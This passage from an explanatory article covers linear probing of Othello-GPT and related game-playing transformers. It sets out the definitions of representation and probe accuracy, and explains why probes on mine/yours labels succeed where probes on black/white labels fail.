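# Linear probes for board state in game-playing sequence models: definitions, validation and what each supports

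## The games, the models and the tools

Linear probing for board state tests whether a neural network that receives only the moves of a board game also represents the resulting position in its internal activations. The networks are sequence models, which take in a list of symbols and assign a probability to each symbol that could come next, as a language model does with words. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) started this line of work in *Emergent World Representations*, where they trained such a model on lists of Othello moves and then recovered the board from its activations. They wanted to know whether a language model that predicts well has learned only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between symbols, or has built some internal representation of the process that produced the symbols. Board games are useful for studying this question because a short program can describe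 that process, whereas nobody can write it down for ordinary text.

### Othello as a list of moves

In Othello, two players, Black and White, share an 8×8 board and a stock of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that, in at least one straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal), an unbroken run of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. This is called flanking, and every flanked disc flips to the player's colour. A player who cannot flank any discs loses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal moves into three types: a disc on an occupied square, a disc on an empty square that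 flanks nothing, and a disc that would have been legal on the opponent's turn.

A short game shows why a list of moves describes the board poorly. Li and colleagues label the rows A to H and the columns 1 to 8, so the centre squares are D4, D5, E4 and E5. Black opens at C5 and White replies at C6.

| Square | Start | After Black's C5 | After White's C6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black | black |
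| C6 | empty | empty | white |
| D4 | black | black | black |
| D5 | white | black | white |
| E4 | white | white | white |
| E5 | black | black | black |

Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5 and turns it black. White replies at C6, which traps the D5 disc along the diagonal to E4 and turns it white again. Black may now play D6, because the white disc on D5 lies between D6 and Black's disc on D4. If White had replied at C4 instead, D4 would have turned white, D5 would have stayed black, and D6 would be illegal. The sequences C5–C6 and C5–C4 differ by one move, and the legality of D6 depends on the discs on D4 and D5, which appear in neither sequence.

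Each move is a token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary. There are 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre four, with A4 the 4th and H6 the 58th. A token is only an index, so it doesn't encode the colour of the disc or the fact that C4 lies directly below B4. Lost turns aren't recorded either. As Cao and colleagues point out, the same colour just moves twice in a row, so working out whose turn it is requires replaying the game rather than counting moves.

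### Othello-GPT and its legal moves

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It is very small, with 8 layers, a width of 512 and about 25 million parameters. The model first looks up a vector of 512 learned numbers for each token. The 8 layers then update these vectors in turn, using only the current move and earlier ones at each position. Finally, the model converts each resulting vector into a score for each of the 60 tokens. Training adjusts all the weights, which start out random, to raise the probability of the move actually played. The model never receives a board, a rule or a reward for winning.

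Li and colleagues trained versions of their model on two datasets. The championship set combines 7,605 games from one online archive of human play with 132,921 from another, and a fifth of the games were held back for validation. The synthetic set has 20 million training games and 3,796,010 validation games, all made of random legal moves.

The random games make the ideal prediction easy to state. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a game by a starting board $B_0$, an update rule $U$ that gives the new board after a move, and a legality rule $V$ that gives the set of moves allowed on a board. After moves $m_1, \dots, m_k$ the board is

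$$B_k = U(m_k, B_{k-1}),$$

and if players choose evenly among legal moves, the best possible predictor assigns

$$P(m \mid m_1, \dots, m_k) = \frac{1}{|V(B_k)|} \text{ for } m \in V(B_k), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Past moves affect which moves are legal only through the current board and whose turn it is. A model that tracked both would therefore have all it needs to predict the next-move probabilities. This is a reason to look for a board representation in the network, but it doesn't prove that one exists, since a network could compute the same probabilities another way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained model as having learned a uniform distribution over the legal moves.

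(Published accounts of the random games differ a little. Li and colleagues write of sampling evenly among the leaves of the game tree, that is, among finished games, while Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write of an even choice among valid moves. Strictly these are different distributions, because some moves open up more continuations than others. When Cao and colleagues checked the early moves in a public corpus of 990,623 such games, the frequencies fitted an even choice at each move.)

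At every position in the validation games, Li and colleagues checked whether the move each model rated most probable was legal. The error rate was 0.01% for the model trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network with random weights. The championship model had far fewer games to learn from, and people who play to win leave most legal moves unplayed. Cao and colleagues also cite evidence that the championship model does not treat the same board as the same state when different moves lead to it.

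The top-choice test is lenient because it only checks whether the model's highest-ranked move is legal. Chawla and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on 20 million games and scored the whole distribution, on a scale where 0 means guessing evenly among all moves and 1 means matching the true odds exactly. Their model scored 0.995. Cao and colleagues instead had Othello-GPT play out 1,000 complete games, drawing each move at random according to the model's own probabilities, and 885 of the games were entirely legal. With 58 generated moves per game, that is roughly one illegal move in 500, and the risk grows as the game goes on. This is consistent with the 0.01% figure, because random draws occasionally pick low-probability illegal moves that the top-choice test ignores. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also ran the top-choice test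 on seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, with both championship and synthetic games.

A model could achieve a low error rate by memorising games. Li and colleagues tested for this by training the model on a new set of 20 million games, none of which opened at C5. Black has four possible opening moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4), so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The model's error rate on test sequences it had never received was 0.02%, about as low as before, which memorised sequences cannot explain. They note in a footnote that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some boards in the test games may well have come up in training. But the network receives only moves, so it had no boards to memorise. The test does not rule out that the model learned many rules of thumb about which tokens go together, general enough to apply to an unfamiliar opening. Error rates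 alone cannot distinguish this from tracking the board.

### Why researchers use games

Games are useful for studying probes because the move tokens and the fixed rules together determine a single board at every step, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets out. A program can therefore label every square of every position in millions of games without human judgement, and it can just as easily work out the board that would have followed from a different move.

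Othello is also convenient because the difficulty of its labels varies in a known way. Telling whether a square is occupied is nearly trivial, since it means checking whether the square's token has appeared in the move list, and Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the input can express this. The colour of a disc is harder to determine because it depends on every later move that flanked that square, and each of those moves depended on the colours of other squares at the time. A classifier that could only add up evidence from the raw move list would do well on empty squares and badly on colours.

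The forerunner of this work used chess and tested the model only through its output. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 real games. They wrote each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 becomes the two tokens f1 and b5. This notation lets the model's ordinary next-token predictions test whether it tracks the board. Given the game so far plus the token f1, the model should predict a square that the piece on f1 can move to. If that piece is a bishop, predicting g1 shows that the model has not tracked the piece's type, and predicting g2 while a pawn stands there shows that it has not tracked the pawn.

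On 1,000 positions from deep in the game (51 to 100 moves in), the model trained on the full 200,000 games named a legal ending square 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player moved next, and 91.9% of the time for some other movable piece. With only 15,000 training games, the first figure fell to 74.0%. A second version of the test checks piece location more directly. Toshniwal and colleagues added a letter for the type of piece to a random share of the training moves, so that they could prompt the trained model with a letter, such as N for knight, and read off a square. The answers were right 100% of the time for the type of piece about to move and 99.6% of the time for other types. These figures are higher, but the extra letters gave the model a little information about the board during training.

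All of this behavioural evidence strongly suggests that something in the network keeps track of the pieces, but it doesn't show what form this takes or whether it amounts to a representation of the board. Li and colleagues took up these questions, which required tools for examining the network's internals.

### Activations, probes and features

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer and one position in the sequence. In Othello-GPT, it has 512 entries. The activation at each position depends only on the moves up to that point, so researchers can pair the activation at move 20 with the board after move 20.

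Probes usually read from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Within layer $l$ the additions come in two steps, which Nanda and colleagues write in essentially this form:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Att}_l(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

Att stands for the layer's 8 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP stands for a small network that works on each position separately. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to what is already there, so information that an early layer added can remain readable in later layers.

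A linear probe is a classifier that takes an activation $x$ and scores each possible answer by a weighted sum of its entries. For one Othello square with three possible contents, the probe is

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx), \qquad \text{softmax}(z)_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $W$ holds three rows of 512 weights and softmax converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to one. A full set for 64 squares comes to 98,304 weights. To train it, researchers freeze the model, run it over many games, and pair each activation with the board that a program computes from the same moves. Only $W$ changes. The probe plays no part in the model's own choice of moves.

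The relevant score is a probe's accuracy on data held out from its training, but researchers split the data differently. Cao and colleagues split it by game, so no game appeared in both the training and test sets. Li and colleagues split individual pairs of activation and square at random, so two neighbouring positions from one game, with nearly identical boards, can end up in different sets.

A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network where the weighted sum was:

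$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x)),$$

with ReLU replacing every negative number by zero. The middle layer lets the probe combine entries in ways no single weighted sum can. That makes it more sensitive, and it also muddies the interpretation, since a capable enough probe may be doing part of the computation itself. The choice matters in practice: Li and colleagues got good results only from nonlinear probes, a finding that later work revised by changing the labels.

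Accuracy is a bad measure for anything rare. Take a detector for "there is a knight on f3", and suppose this is true in 100 of 1,000 positions. A detector that never fires is right 90% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore count three things: true positives (TP), where the detector fires and should; false positives (FP), where it fires and should not; and false negatives (FN), where it stays silent and should have fired. Then

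$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If there are 100 true cases and the detector fires 80 times, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A detector therefore cannot score well by firing constantly or only in obvious cases. Nanda and colleagues switched from accuracy to F1 for this reason when they probed for the squares that a move has just flipped, which are few on any given turn.

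A probe needs labels, so researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, called a feature, has a strength that is zero on most inputs. Cao and colleagues use autoencoders with 8,192 features for Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions. Researchers then have to check against the same computed boards whether any of those features corresponds to a disc on a particular square.

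## What it can mean to say that a model represents the board

Researchers who write that Othello-GPT "represents the board" can mean at least four different things:

- Information: a reader with unlimited computing power could work out the board from the model's activations.
- Accessibility: a simple reader, such as a weighted sum, could do the same.
- Use: the model's later layers draw on this information when they score the next move.
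- Misrepresentation: an activation can stand for the wrong board, and the model then predicts moves that suit the wrong board.

A reader here is anything that takes the activation as input, whether a probe that researchers attach or a later layer of the model. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) took the concepts of information, use and misrepresentation from the philosophy of cognitive science and turned them into tests for neural networks. Her tests include accessibility through the choice of probes.

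After the opening moves C5 and C6, White has a disc on D5 and Black has four legal moves: C7, D6, E3 and F4. If that disc were black, D6 would be illegal, B7 and F3 would become legal, and the other three moves would stay legal. An activation carries information about D5 if it differs systematically between games with a white disc there and games with a black one. The information is accessible if a weighted sum of the activation's components can detect the difference. The model uses the information if changing that part of the activation moves probability from D6 to B7 and F3. The model misrepresents D5 if, in an ordinary game with a white disc there, it favours B7 and F3 because its activation resembles those that normally occur with a black disc on D5.

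### The move list already contains the board

Information theory measures uncertainty about the board $B$ by its entropy $H(B)$, the average number of bits needed to specify it. The information that a move list $M$ carries about the board is the amount by which knowing $M$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(B;M) = H(B) - H(B \mid M).$$

The rules turn each list of moves into exactly one board, so $H(B \mid M) = 0$ and the move list carries the maximum, $H(B)$. An activation $h$ is computed from the moves and nothing else, so it can keep this information or lose some of it, but it cannot add any:

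$$I(B;h) \le I(B;M) = H(B).$$

By this measure, no layer of any network can represent the board better than the text file of moves does.

The claim that activations carry information about the board therefore has little content. Before the first attention layer, the activation at move 20 depends only on that move and its place in the sequence, so it lacks most of the information about the board. Finding information about the whole board at a later layer shows that attention has brought in the earlier moves. But a network that only copied those moves forward, without working out any flips, would also have this information.

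A useful definition has to restrict the reader or require that the model use the information. Restricting the reader means replacing $I(B;h)$ with something like

$$I_{\mathcal{G}}(h \to B) = H(B) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L(g),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of permitted readers and $L(g)$ is the cross-entropy loss of reader $g$, the average number of bits by which the true board surprises it. Harding notes a related measure called "usable information". If $\mathcal{G}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary information again. If it contains only weighted sums, the raw move list does badly on disc colours. And unlike ordinary information, this quantity can grow from one layer to the next, since a layer can do work that the reader cannot. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how much of that work Othello-GPT has done by taking as a floor the board as it would stand if no disc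 ever flipped. With each disc labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move, a linear probe recovers 92% of the gap between this floor and a perfect score.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding splits a model at a chosen layer. The upstream part turns the input into an activation $h$, and the downstream part turns $h$ into the output. Let $Z$ be a property of the input, such as the contents of D5. Her three criteria are that the activations bear information about $Z$, that the model uses this information to perform its task, and that an activation could in principle misrepresent $Z$. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation. She does not present them as necessary and sufficient conditions, but she adds in a footnote that practitioners could treat them as roughly so in many experiments.

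Her information criterion holds if somebody can train a probe that reaches a low loss on unseen inputs. The reason is that a probe's expected loss can never fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, so

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - L(g).$$

If D5 were equally likely to be black, white or empty, $H(Z)$ would be about 1.58 bits, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits would show that the activations contain at least 1.48 bits of information about D5. This is only a lower bound, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. A different probe might find it in the same activations.

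Use is harder to test. The idea is to make the activation less informative about D5, leave everything else alone, and check whether the model's predictions get worse. However, nobody knows in advance how the downstream layers decode D5, and the same 512 numbers also carry information about other squares. Harding deals with both problems by treating probes as stand-ins, or proxies, for the downstream layers. Let $\mathcal{G}_Z$ be the set of successful probes for $Z$ that could plausibly resemble what those layers do. An edit $a$ removes information about $Z$ if it makes every one of these probes less certain:

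$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) \quad \text{for all } g \in \mathcal{G}_Z.$$

The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. In Othello, these properties would include the contents of the other 63 squares and whose turn it is.

The output then has to get worse "in an expected way". In the C5, C6 position, the legality of C7, E3 and F4 does not depend on D5, so these moves should remain likely. D6 should lose probability, and B7 and F3 should gain some. If the probability went to A1 instead, the predictions would also get worse, but probably because the edit had damaged something else. Researchers also have to pick positions where the property matters, since on many boards the colour of a given disc does not affect which moves are legal. If no edit can change the information about one property without changing the information about another, Harding accepts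 that it may be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher takes a position where the model predicts badly and edits the activation so that the stand-in probes move towards the true contents of a square, while keeping the other probes' predictions steady. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented that square. Activations that never carry any information about a square, such as D5, do not represent it at all, so they cannot misrepresent it.

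### Why it matters that a state can be wrong

A list of moves cannot be wrong about the board, because the moves determine the board. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes a general distinction between information, which is always true, and representation, which may be false. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. A rock and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but a natural response is that only the thermometer has the function of representing it. That function allows the thermometer, unlike the rock, to be wrong.

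Suppose an activation pattern usually occurs when the disc on D5 is black but sometimes occurs when it is white. We could count the white cases as errors, or we could say that the pattern means "black on D5, or white on D5 in certain unusual games", in which case it is never wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this as Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind, with the example of a horse in poor light that triggers the state normally triggered by dogs. Part of its answer is that a state's content depends on its function in the system, and that functions can arise through learning as well as evolution.

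On this account, the pattern in Othello-GPT would mean "black on D5". It leads the model to favour B7 and F3, and training strengthened this effect because those predictions fit the game when D5 is black. If the pattern occurs when D5 is white, it leads the model to predict illegal moves, and the pattern would then be false.

*Use and usability* (2026) describes a less demanding standard for misrepresentation than Harding's. If a usable format is one that a linear decoder can read, then the mistakes that even the best possible linear decoder makes may count as misrepresentations. But such a mistake could be the decoder's rather than the model's, since a later layer might correctly read a square that the probe gets wrong. Harding requires that correcting the activation improve the model's own output.

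Not everyone accepts the criterion. Harding follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so the capacity for error need not be a criterion for diagnosing representations. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which it thinks a general account should avoid. That objection hardly matters for Othello-GPT, which has only one task. But without the misrepresentation criterion, something else must rule out the move list as a representation of the board. Requiring that the model use the representation is unlikely to do this, since Othello-GPT obviously uses its input, so the move list must be excluded mostly by restricting the reader.

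### Outside readers and inside readers

One objection to restricting the kind of probe is that the model itself never uses a probe. How easily a probe can extract the board depends on both the probe and the activations, so it doesn't seem to be evidence of what the model does.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the example of a pond to show that a system can carry information without representing it. Somebody throws in block letters that spell a word, and a suitable apparatus decodes the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They hold that standard probing supports only the information criterion. The philosopher David Freeborn reaches a similar position in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On his account, a system understands a property only if it can derive claims about that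 property from its own internal model, by a fixed procedure that belongs to the system. A probe trained after the fact, such as an Othello probe, may provide evidence that the internal model carries certain information, but it does not amount to a competence of the system unless it becomes part of the system.

The objection is especially serious for nonlinear probes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probes in the original Othello-GPT experiments computed the board themselves. In the extreme case, a large enough probe trained on activations that merely copied the move list would learn the rules of Othello.

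The best reply is that the model's later layers also read the residual stream, and they begin with the same kind of operation as a linear probe. After a normalising step, every later attention head and MLP forms weighted sums of the stream's entries. If a linear probe can extract the contents of D5, then the next layer could do so too, without further computation. This is the point of Harding's stand-in probes. She suggests that they should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same type should do equally well. She also explains that researchers commonly reject probes that can memorise arbitrary labels because such probes would be poor stand-ins, on the assumption that the downstream layers do not decode by memorising.

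This reply shows only that the model could read the board. An intervention is still needed to show that it does. The restriction to linear probes may also be too strict, because later layers apply nonlinear steps after their weighted sums. Harding treats her constraints as open to revision and a full account of the right probes as an unsolved problem. Millière and Buckner caution that a linear encoding of the board does not rule out that the model also uses a nonlinear one. They mention that the probe can be connected to the model's later components by checking whether those components' weights line up with the direction the probe found.

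A second reply is that Othello-GPT, unlike the pond, was trained, and its weights changed only in ways meant to improve its predictions. Tracking which discs flip takes a lot of computation, so if the finished board is easy to read from the model, it probably helps with something. Millière and Buckner think it reasonable to assume that the model acquired its internal board because this improved its predictions of legal moves. They also warn that networks tend to rely on shallow shortcuts as long as those work, so the assumption needs testing.

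### How philosophers have read Othello-GPT

Philosophers who discuss Othello-GPT mostly agree about the experiments but disagree about what "represents" should mean. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) presents the most permissive view, which comes from Fred Dretske and others. This view holds that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it. On this view, if a probe given only the model's activations is almost always right, the activations likely represent what it detects. But the view as stated makes carrying information a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Inferring a likely representation from an accurate probe requires an extra premise, because a powerful decoder could recover the board just as reliably from the raw move list.

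*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says more cautiously that successful board probes suggest the network encodes the board. It notes that probing in general can detect information without showing that the network uses it, and that interventions can sometimes make up for this.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the case as a compelling positive example and offers an analogy. Someone listening to a caller announce legal Othello moves discovers a grid of two kinds of seeds that exactly matches the current game. The listener would naturally conclude that the caller is keeping track of the board and basing the calls on it. The grid is good evidence of tracking, and because the listener can read it at a glance, it is also evidence of accessibility. It does not show that the calls depend on the grid, which the listener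 could settle by swapping a seed and waiting for the next call.

Researchers have done the equivalent with Othello-GPT by editing its activations, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Based on the probes and these interventions, Millière and Buckner conclude that there is "tentative evidence" that transformers can acquire world models, at least in toy domains. They do not extend the conclusion to large language models, for which they found comparable evidence from interventions sorely lacking.

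### Three cases that test the definitions

A good definition should exclude things that do not represent the board in any interesting sense, such as the move list alone, a network with random weights, or a network that computes the board state but never uses it in later computation.

| Case | Information | Accessible to a linear reader | Use | Can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move list | complete | empty squares yes, colours poorly | yes, as the model's input | no |
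| Random network | almost complete in principle | in part | no | no |
| Unread board | complete | yes | no | no |

In a random network, two different move lists will almost never produce the same activation once attention has combined information from the earlier moves. A decoder of unlimited complexity could therefore recover the moves and replay the game. A linear probe recovers only part of the board, and the amount it recovers is a baseline for probes on trained models. A random network doesn't meet the use criterion, because it has no success at the task to explain. Training also hasn't given its states a function, so none of them can count as a mistaken representation of "black on D5".

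The hardest case for probing is a board that the model stores but never uses. Othello-GPT's last step computes 60 move scores as weighted sums of 512 numbers. Ignoring a normalising step that rescales the whole vector, at least 452 independent directions in that space have no effect on the scores. A full board takes at most 192 numbers, three for each of the 64 squares, so a network could store all of it in those directions. A linear probe would then read the board perfectly, but editing it would change no prediction. *Use and usability* describes the same situation in brains, where information may be stored in one area in a convenient format but never reach the rest of the system. Information stored this way can't help explain behaviour, because it plays no part in producing it.

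Something close to this may happen in practice. Millière and Buckner report that Hazineh and colleagues (2023) trained Othello models of different depths and edited the board information inside them. In the deeper models, the board representation appeared fully developed by the middle layers, and the edits steered the next move. The shallow models did not use the board information causally.

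## Which description of the board a linear probe should predict

A linear probe learns to predict only the labels that researchers supply, and there are two obvious ways to label an Othello board. One labels each square as black, white or empty. The other labels it as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means a disc of the player about to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels to the other. Yet linear probes trained on the two sets give very different results, and switching from one to the other changed researchers' view of whether Othello-GPT represents the board linearly.

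### From a nonlinear board to a linear one

Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty. On the model trained on synthetic games, their linear probes did badly at every layer. The error rate was lowest after layer 3, at 20.4%, and rose to 23.1% after layer 8. Even on a network with random weights, linear probes had errors of only 27% to 29%. Nonlinear probes, which used a two-layer network instead of a weighted sum, had an error of 11.3% after layer 1 and 1.7% after layer 7 of the trained model, but stayed above 25% on the random network. On the model trained on championship games, the lowest errors were 23.6% for linear probes and 9.4% for nonlinear ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

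This result mattered beyond Othello because many researchers who study the internals of networks assume that a network stores each property as a direction in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis). This would make their work much easier. The residual stream is a sum, so they can split any weighted sum of its entries into the contributions of individual attention heads and MLPs. Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that Chris Olah had expected the nonlinear probes to be doing some computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

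The clue came from a single neuron in layer 5. On odd moves it was active when one square held a white disc and the next square on the diagonal held a black one, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. In terms of ownership, the pattern was always an opposing disc next to one of the player's own. Nanda later used a probe to read the neuron's weights and found that the pattern also included an empty square on the other side of the opposing disc. This arrangement makes a move to the empty square legal.

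Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict from the activations of Li's synthetic model whether each square was mine, yours or empty. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 held-out games. Linear probes for colour reached at most 75.0%, and nonlinear ones 98.7%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained their own 8-layer model and obtained nearly the same figures. The table gives accuracy in percent after five of the eight layers, with Li's error rates converted to accuracies.

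| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, colour (Li and colleagues) | 78.1 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Linear, colour (Hazineh and colleagues) | 75.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Nonlinear, colour (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, owner (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

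Linear probes trained on owner labels do better at every layer than nonlinear probes trained on colour labels. This would be surprising if the model stored colours.

(The corresponding table in Nanda and colleagues needs some care, because its columns don't seem to line up. The first column is supposed to be the start of the residual stream, where linear probes score 62.2% for colour and 90.9% for owner. But that is before any attention to earlier moves, so 90.9% is implausibly high. Hazineh and colleagues found 90.8% after layer 1, so the owner figures are probably all one layer further along than their headings. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since the colour probes stay near 75% at every later layer.)

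### Why a weighted sum cannot give the colour

Let $p = +1$ when Black is about to play and $p = -1$ when White is. For a given disc, let $m = +1$ if it belongs to the player about to play and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. If we write black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, the disc's colour is

$$c = mp.$$

The disc on D5 can show all four combinations within the first two moves of a game.

| Moves so far | To play | $p$ | Disc on D5 | $m$ | $c = mp$ |
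|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5, C4 | Black | +1 | black, mine | +1 | +1 |
| C5, C6 | Black | +1 | white, yours | −1 | −1 |
| F4 | White | −1 | white, mine | +1 | −1 |
| C5 | White | −1 | black, yours | −1 | +1 |

Suppose that the activation holds $m$ along one direction and $p$ along another. A linear probe can then compute any score of the form $s = am + bp + k$, where $k$ is a constant. For the sign of $s$ to match the colour in all four cases, we need

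$$a + b + k > 0, \qquad -a - b + k > 0, \qquad a - b + k < 0, \qquad -a + b + k < 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $2k > 0$, and adding the last two gives $2k < 0$. These cannot both hold, so no choice of weights works. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a standard example of a function that a single weighted sum cannot compute.

The proof alone doesn't explain why the colour probes did as badly as they did. A weighted sum can get three of the four cases right, for instance by calling a disc black only when $m$ and $p$ are both $+1$. That would be correct for 75% of discs if the four cases were equally common. But researchers train probes to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If $s$ is the log-odds that the disc is black, the loss on one disc is $\log_2(1 + e^{-cs})$ bits. Averaged over the four cases, $cs$ is zero whatever the weights are:

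$$\overline{cs} = \overline{mp(am + bp + k)} = a\,\overline{p} + b\,\overline{m} + k\,\overline{mp} = 0.$$

The training loss is convex in $cs$, so its average can't be lower than its value at $cs = 0$, which is 1 bit. The probe reaches this minimum by setting all three weights to zero, which gives every disc a 50% chance of being black.

Suppose a probe identifies every empty square correctly but predicts the colour of each disc no better than chance. If a share $f$ of the squares is filled, its error rate is $f/2$, or 25% when half the board is full. Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues observed almost exactly this rate. In the data of Li and colleagues, about 47% of squares were filled, so the predicted error is 23.5%, a little above the 20.4% to 23.1% they measured.

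The four cases are not quite equally common in real games, which could account for the small difference. Each move adds a disc to the mover's side and flips at least one more, so the player about to move tends to have fewer discs than the opponent. Guessing that a disc has the colour of whoever just moved is therefore right more than half the time, and the guess depends only on $p$, which a linear probe can read. A probe that never misjudged an empty square would need to get only 57% of the discs right to bring its error down to 20.4%.

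This explanation makes a prediction. On Black's turns $p$ is always $+1$, so colour and owner are the same thing, and on White's turns they are exact opposites. A linear colour probe restricted to one player's turns should therefore succeed. Nanda trained separate colour probes on odd and even moves, and each was nearly perfect. The direction that separated black from white in one was close to the negative of the same direction in the other. With its labels swapped, a probe trained on one player's turns also worked fairly well on the other's, though less well in the corners. A single colour probe trained on all turns would have to average a direction with its own negative, which leaves almost nothing. (Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, partly because the activation on the first move is about 20 times as long as on any other, so his probes had a slightly easier task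 than Li's.)

The same algebra shows how little a nonlinear probe has to add. When $m$ and $p$ are each $+1$ or $-1$,

$$mp = |m + p| - 1 = \text{ReLU}(m + p) + \text{ReLU}(-m - p) - 1.$$

Two hidden units per square are enough, and the formula also gives 0 for an empty square if we set $m = 0$ there. Nanda speculated that the original nonlinear probes had learned an XOR of this kind. If so, the probes' own computation was only one multiplication per square on a board that the model had already computed, and they did not have to replay the game. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they added hidden units, so in practice their probes benefited from having more than the minimum.

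The failure of the colour probes also suggests that Othello-GPT does not store the product $mp$ along a direction of its own, alongside $m$ and $p$, at any layer. If it did, a linear probe would read the colour easily. A network could store the product this way, but doing so would take extra computation and extra room in the activation.

### Why owners suit the task

With hindsight, the rules of Othello explain why training would favour storing each disc's owner rather than its colour. If we swap the colour of every disc and switch whose turn it is, the same moves stay legal, so legality depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move. A model that stores owners can use them directly, without first combining colours with the turn.

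The behavior of the attention heads fits this account. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to every second move. In the first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend to one player's moves, and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend to the other's. Hazineh and colleagues classified the heads of their own model in the same way, and these two types made up more than 99% of the heads in layers 3 and 4. A head that gathers only one player's moves can pass later components, in a single step, information about where that player has placed discs. This gives a rough map of which player owns each disc, ignoring flips, and fits the probe accuracy of about 91% after one layer. Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller models and found that owner probes did about as well on a one-layer model as after the first layer of a deeper one.

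An alternating pattern of attention tracks the owner only while the players strictly alternate turns. Nanda and colleagues also assign "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number is odd or even. After a player loses a turn, which the move list doesn't record, these labels no longer match the player who is about to move.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested whether the model has a second linear copy of the board, starting from a probe on the activations after layer 5 that had an accuracy of 99.4%. For each square, Singh and colleagues removed from the activations the two directions that separate the probe's three labels, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than choosing among the three labels at random, and they took this as confirmation that the representation is unique. The figure is strange, however, because a probe that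 always answered "empty" should be right about half the time on ordinary boards. Unless the test gave equal weight to the three labels, the new probe failed to learn even how common each label is. The experiment is good evidence against a second copy that is easy to read, but it can't rule out a nonlinear one.

### What the "empty" and "flipped" directions contain

Researchers name a direction after the label they used to find it, but that label may not be the best description. Outside the four centre squares, a square in a legal game is empty exactly when nobody has played its token, so no test on legal games can distinguish "empty" from "not yet played". Researchers can distinguish them by examining the model's weights.

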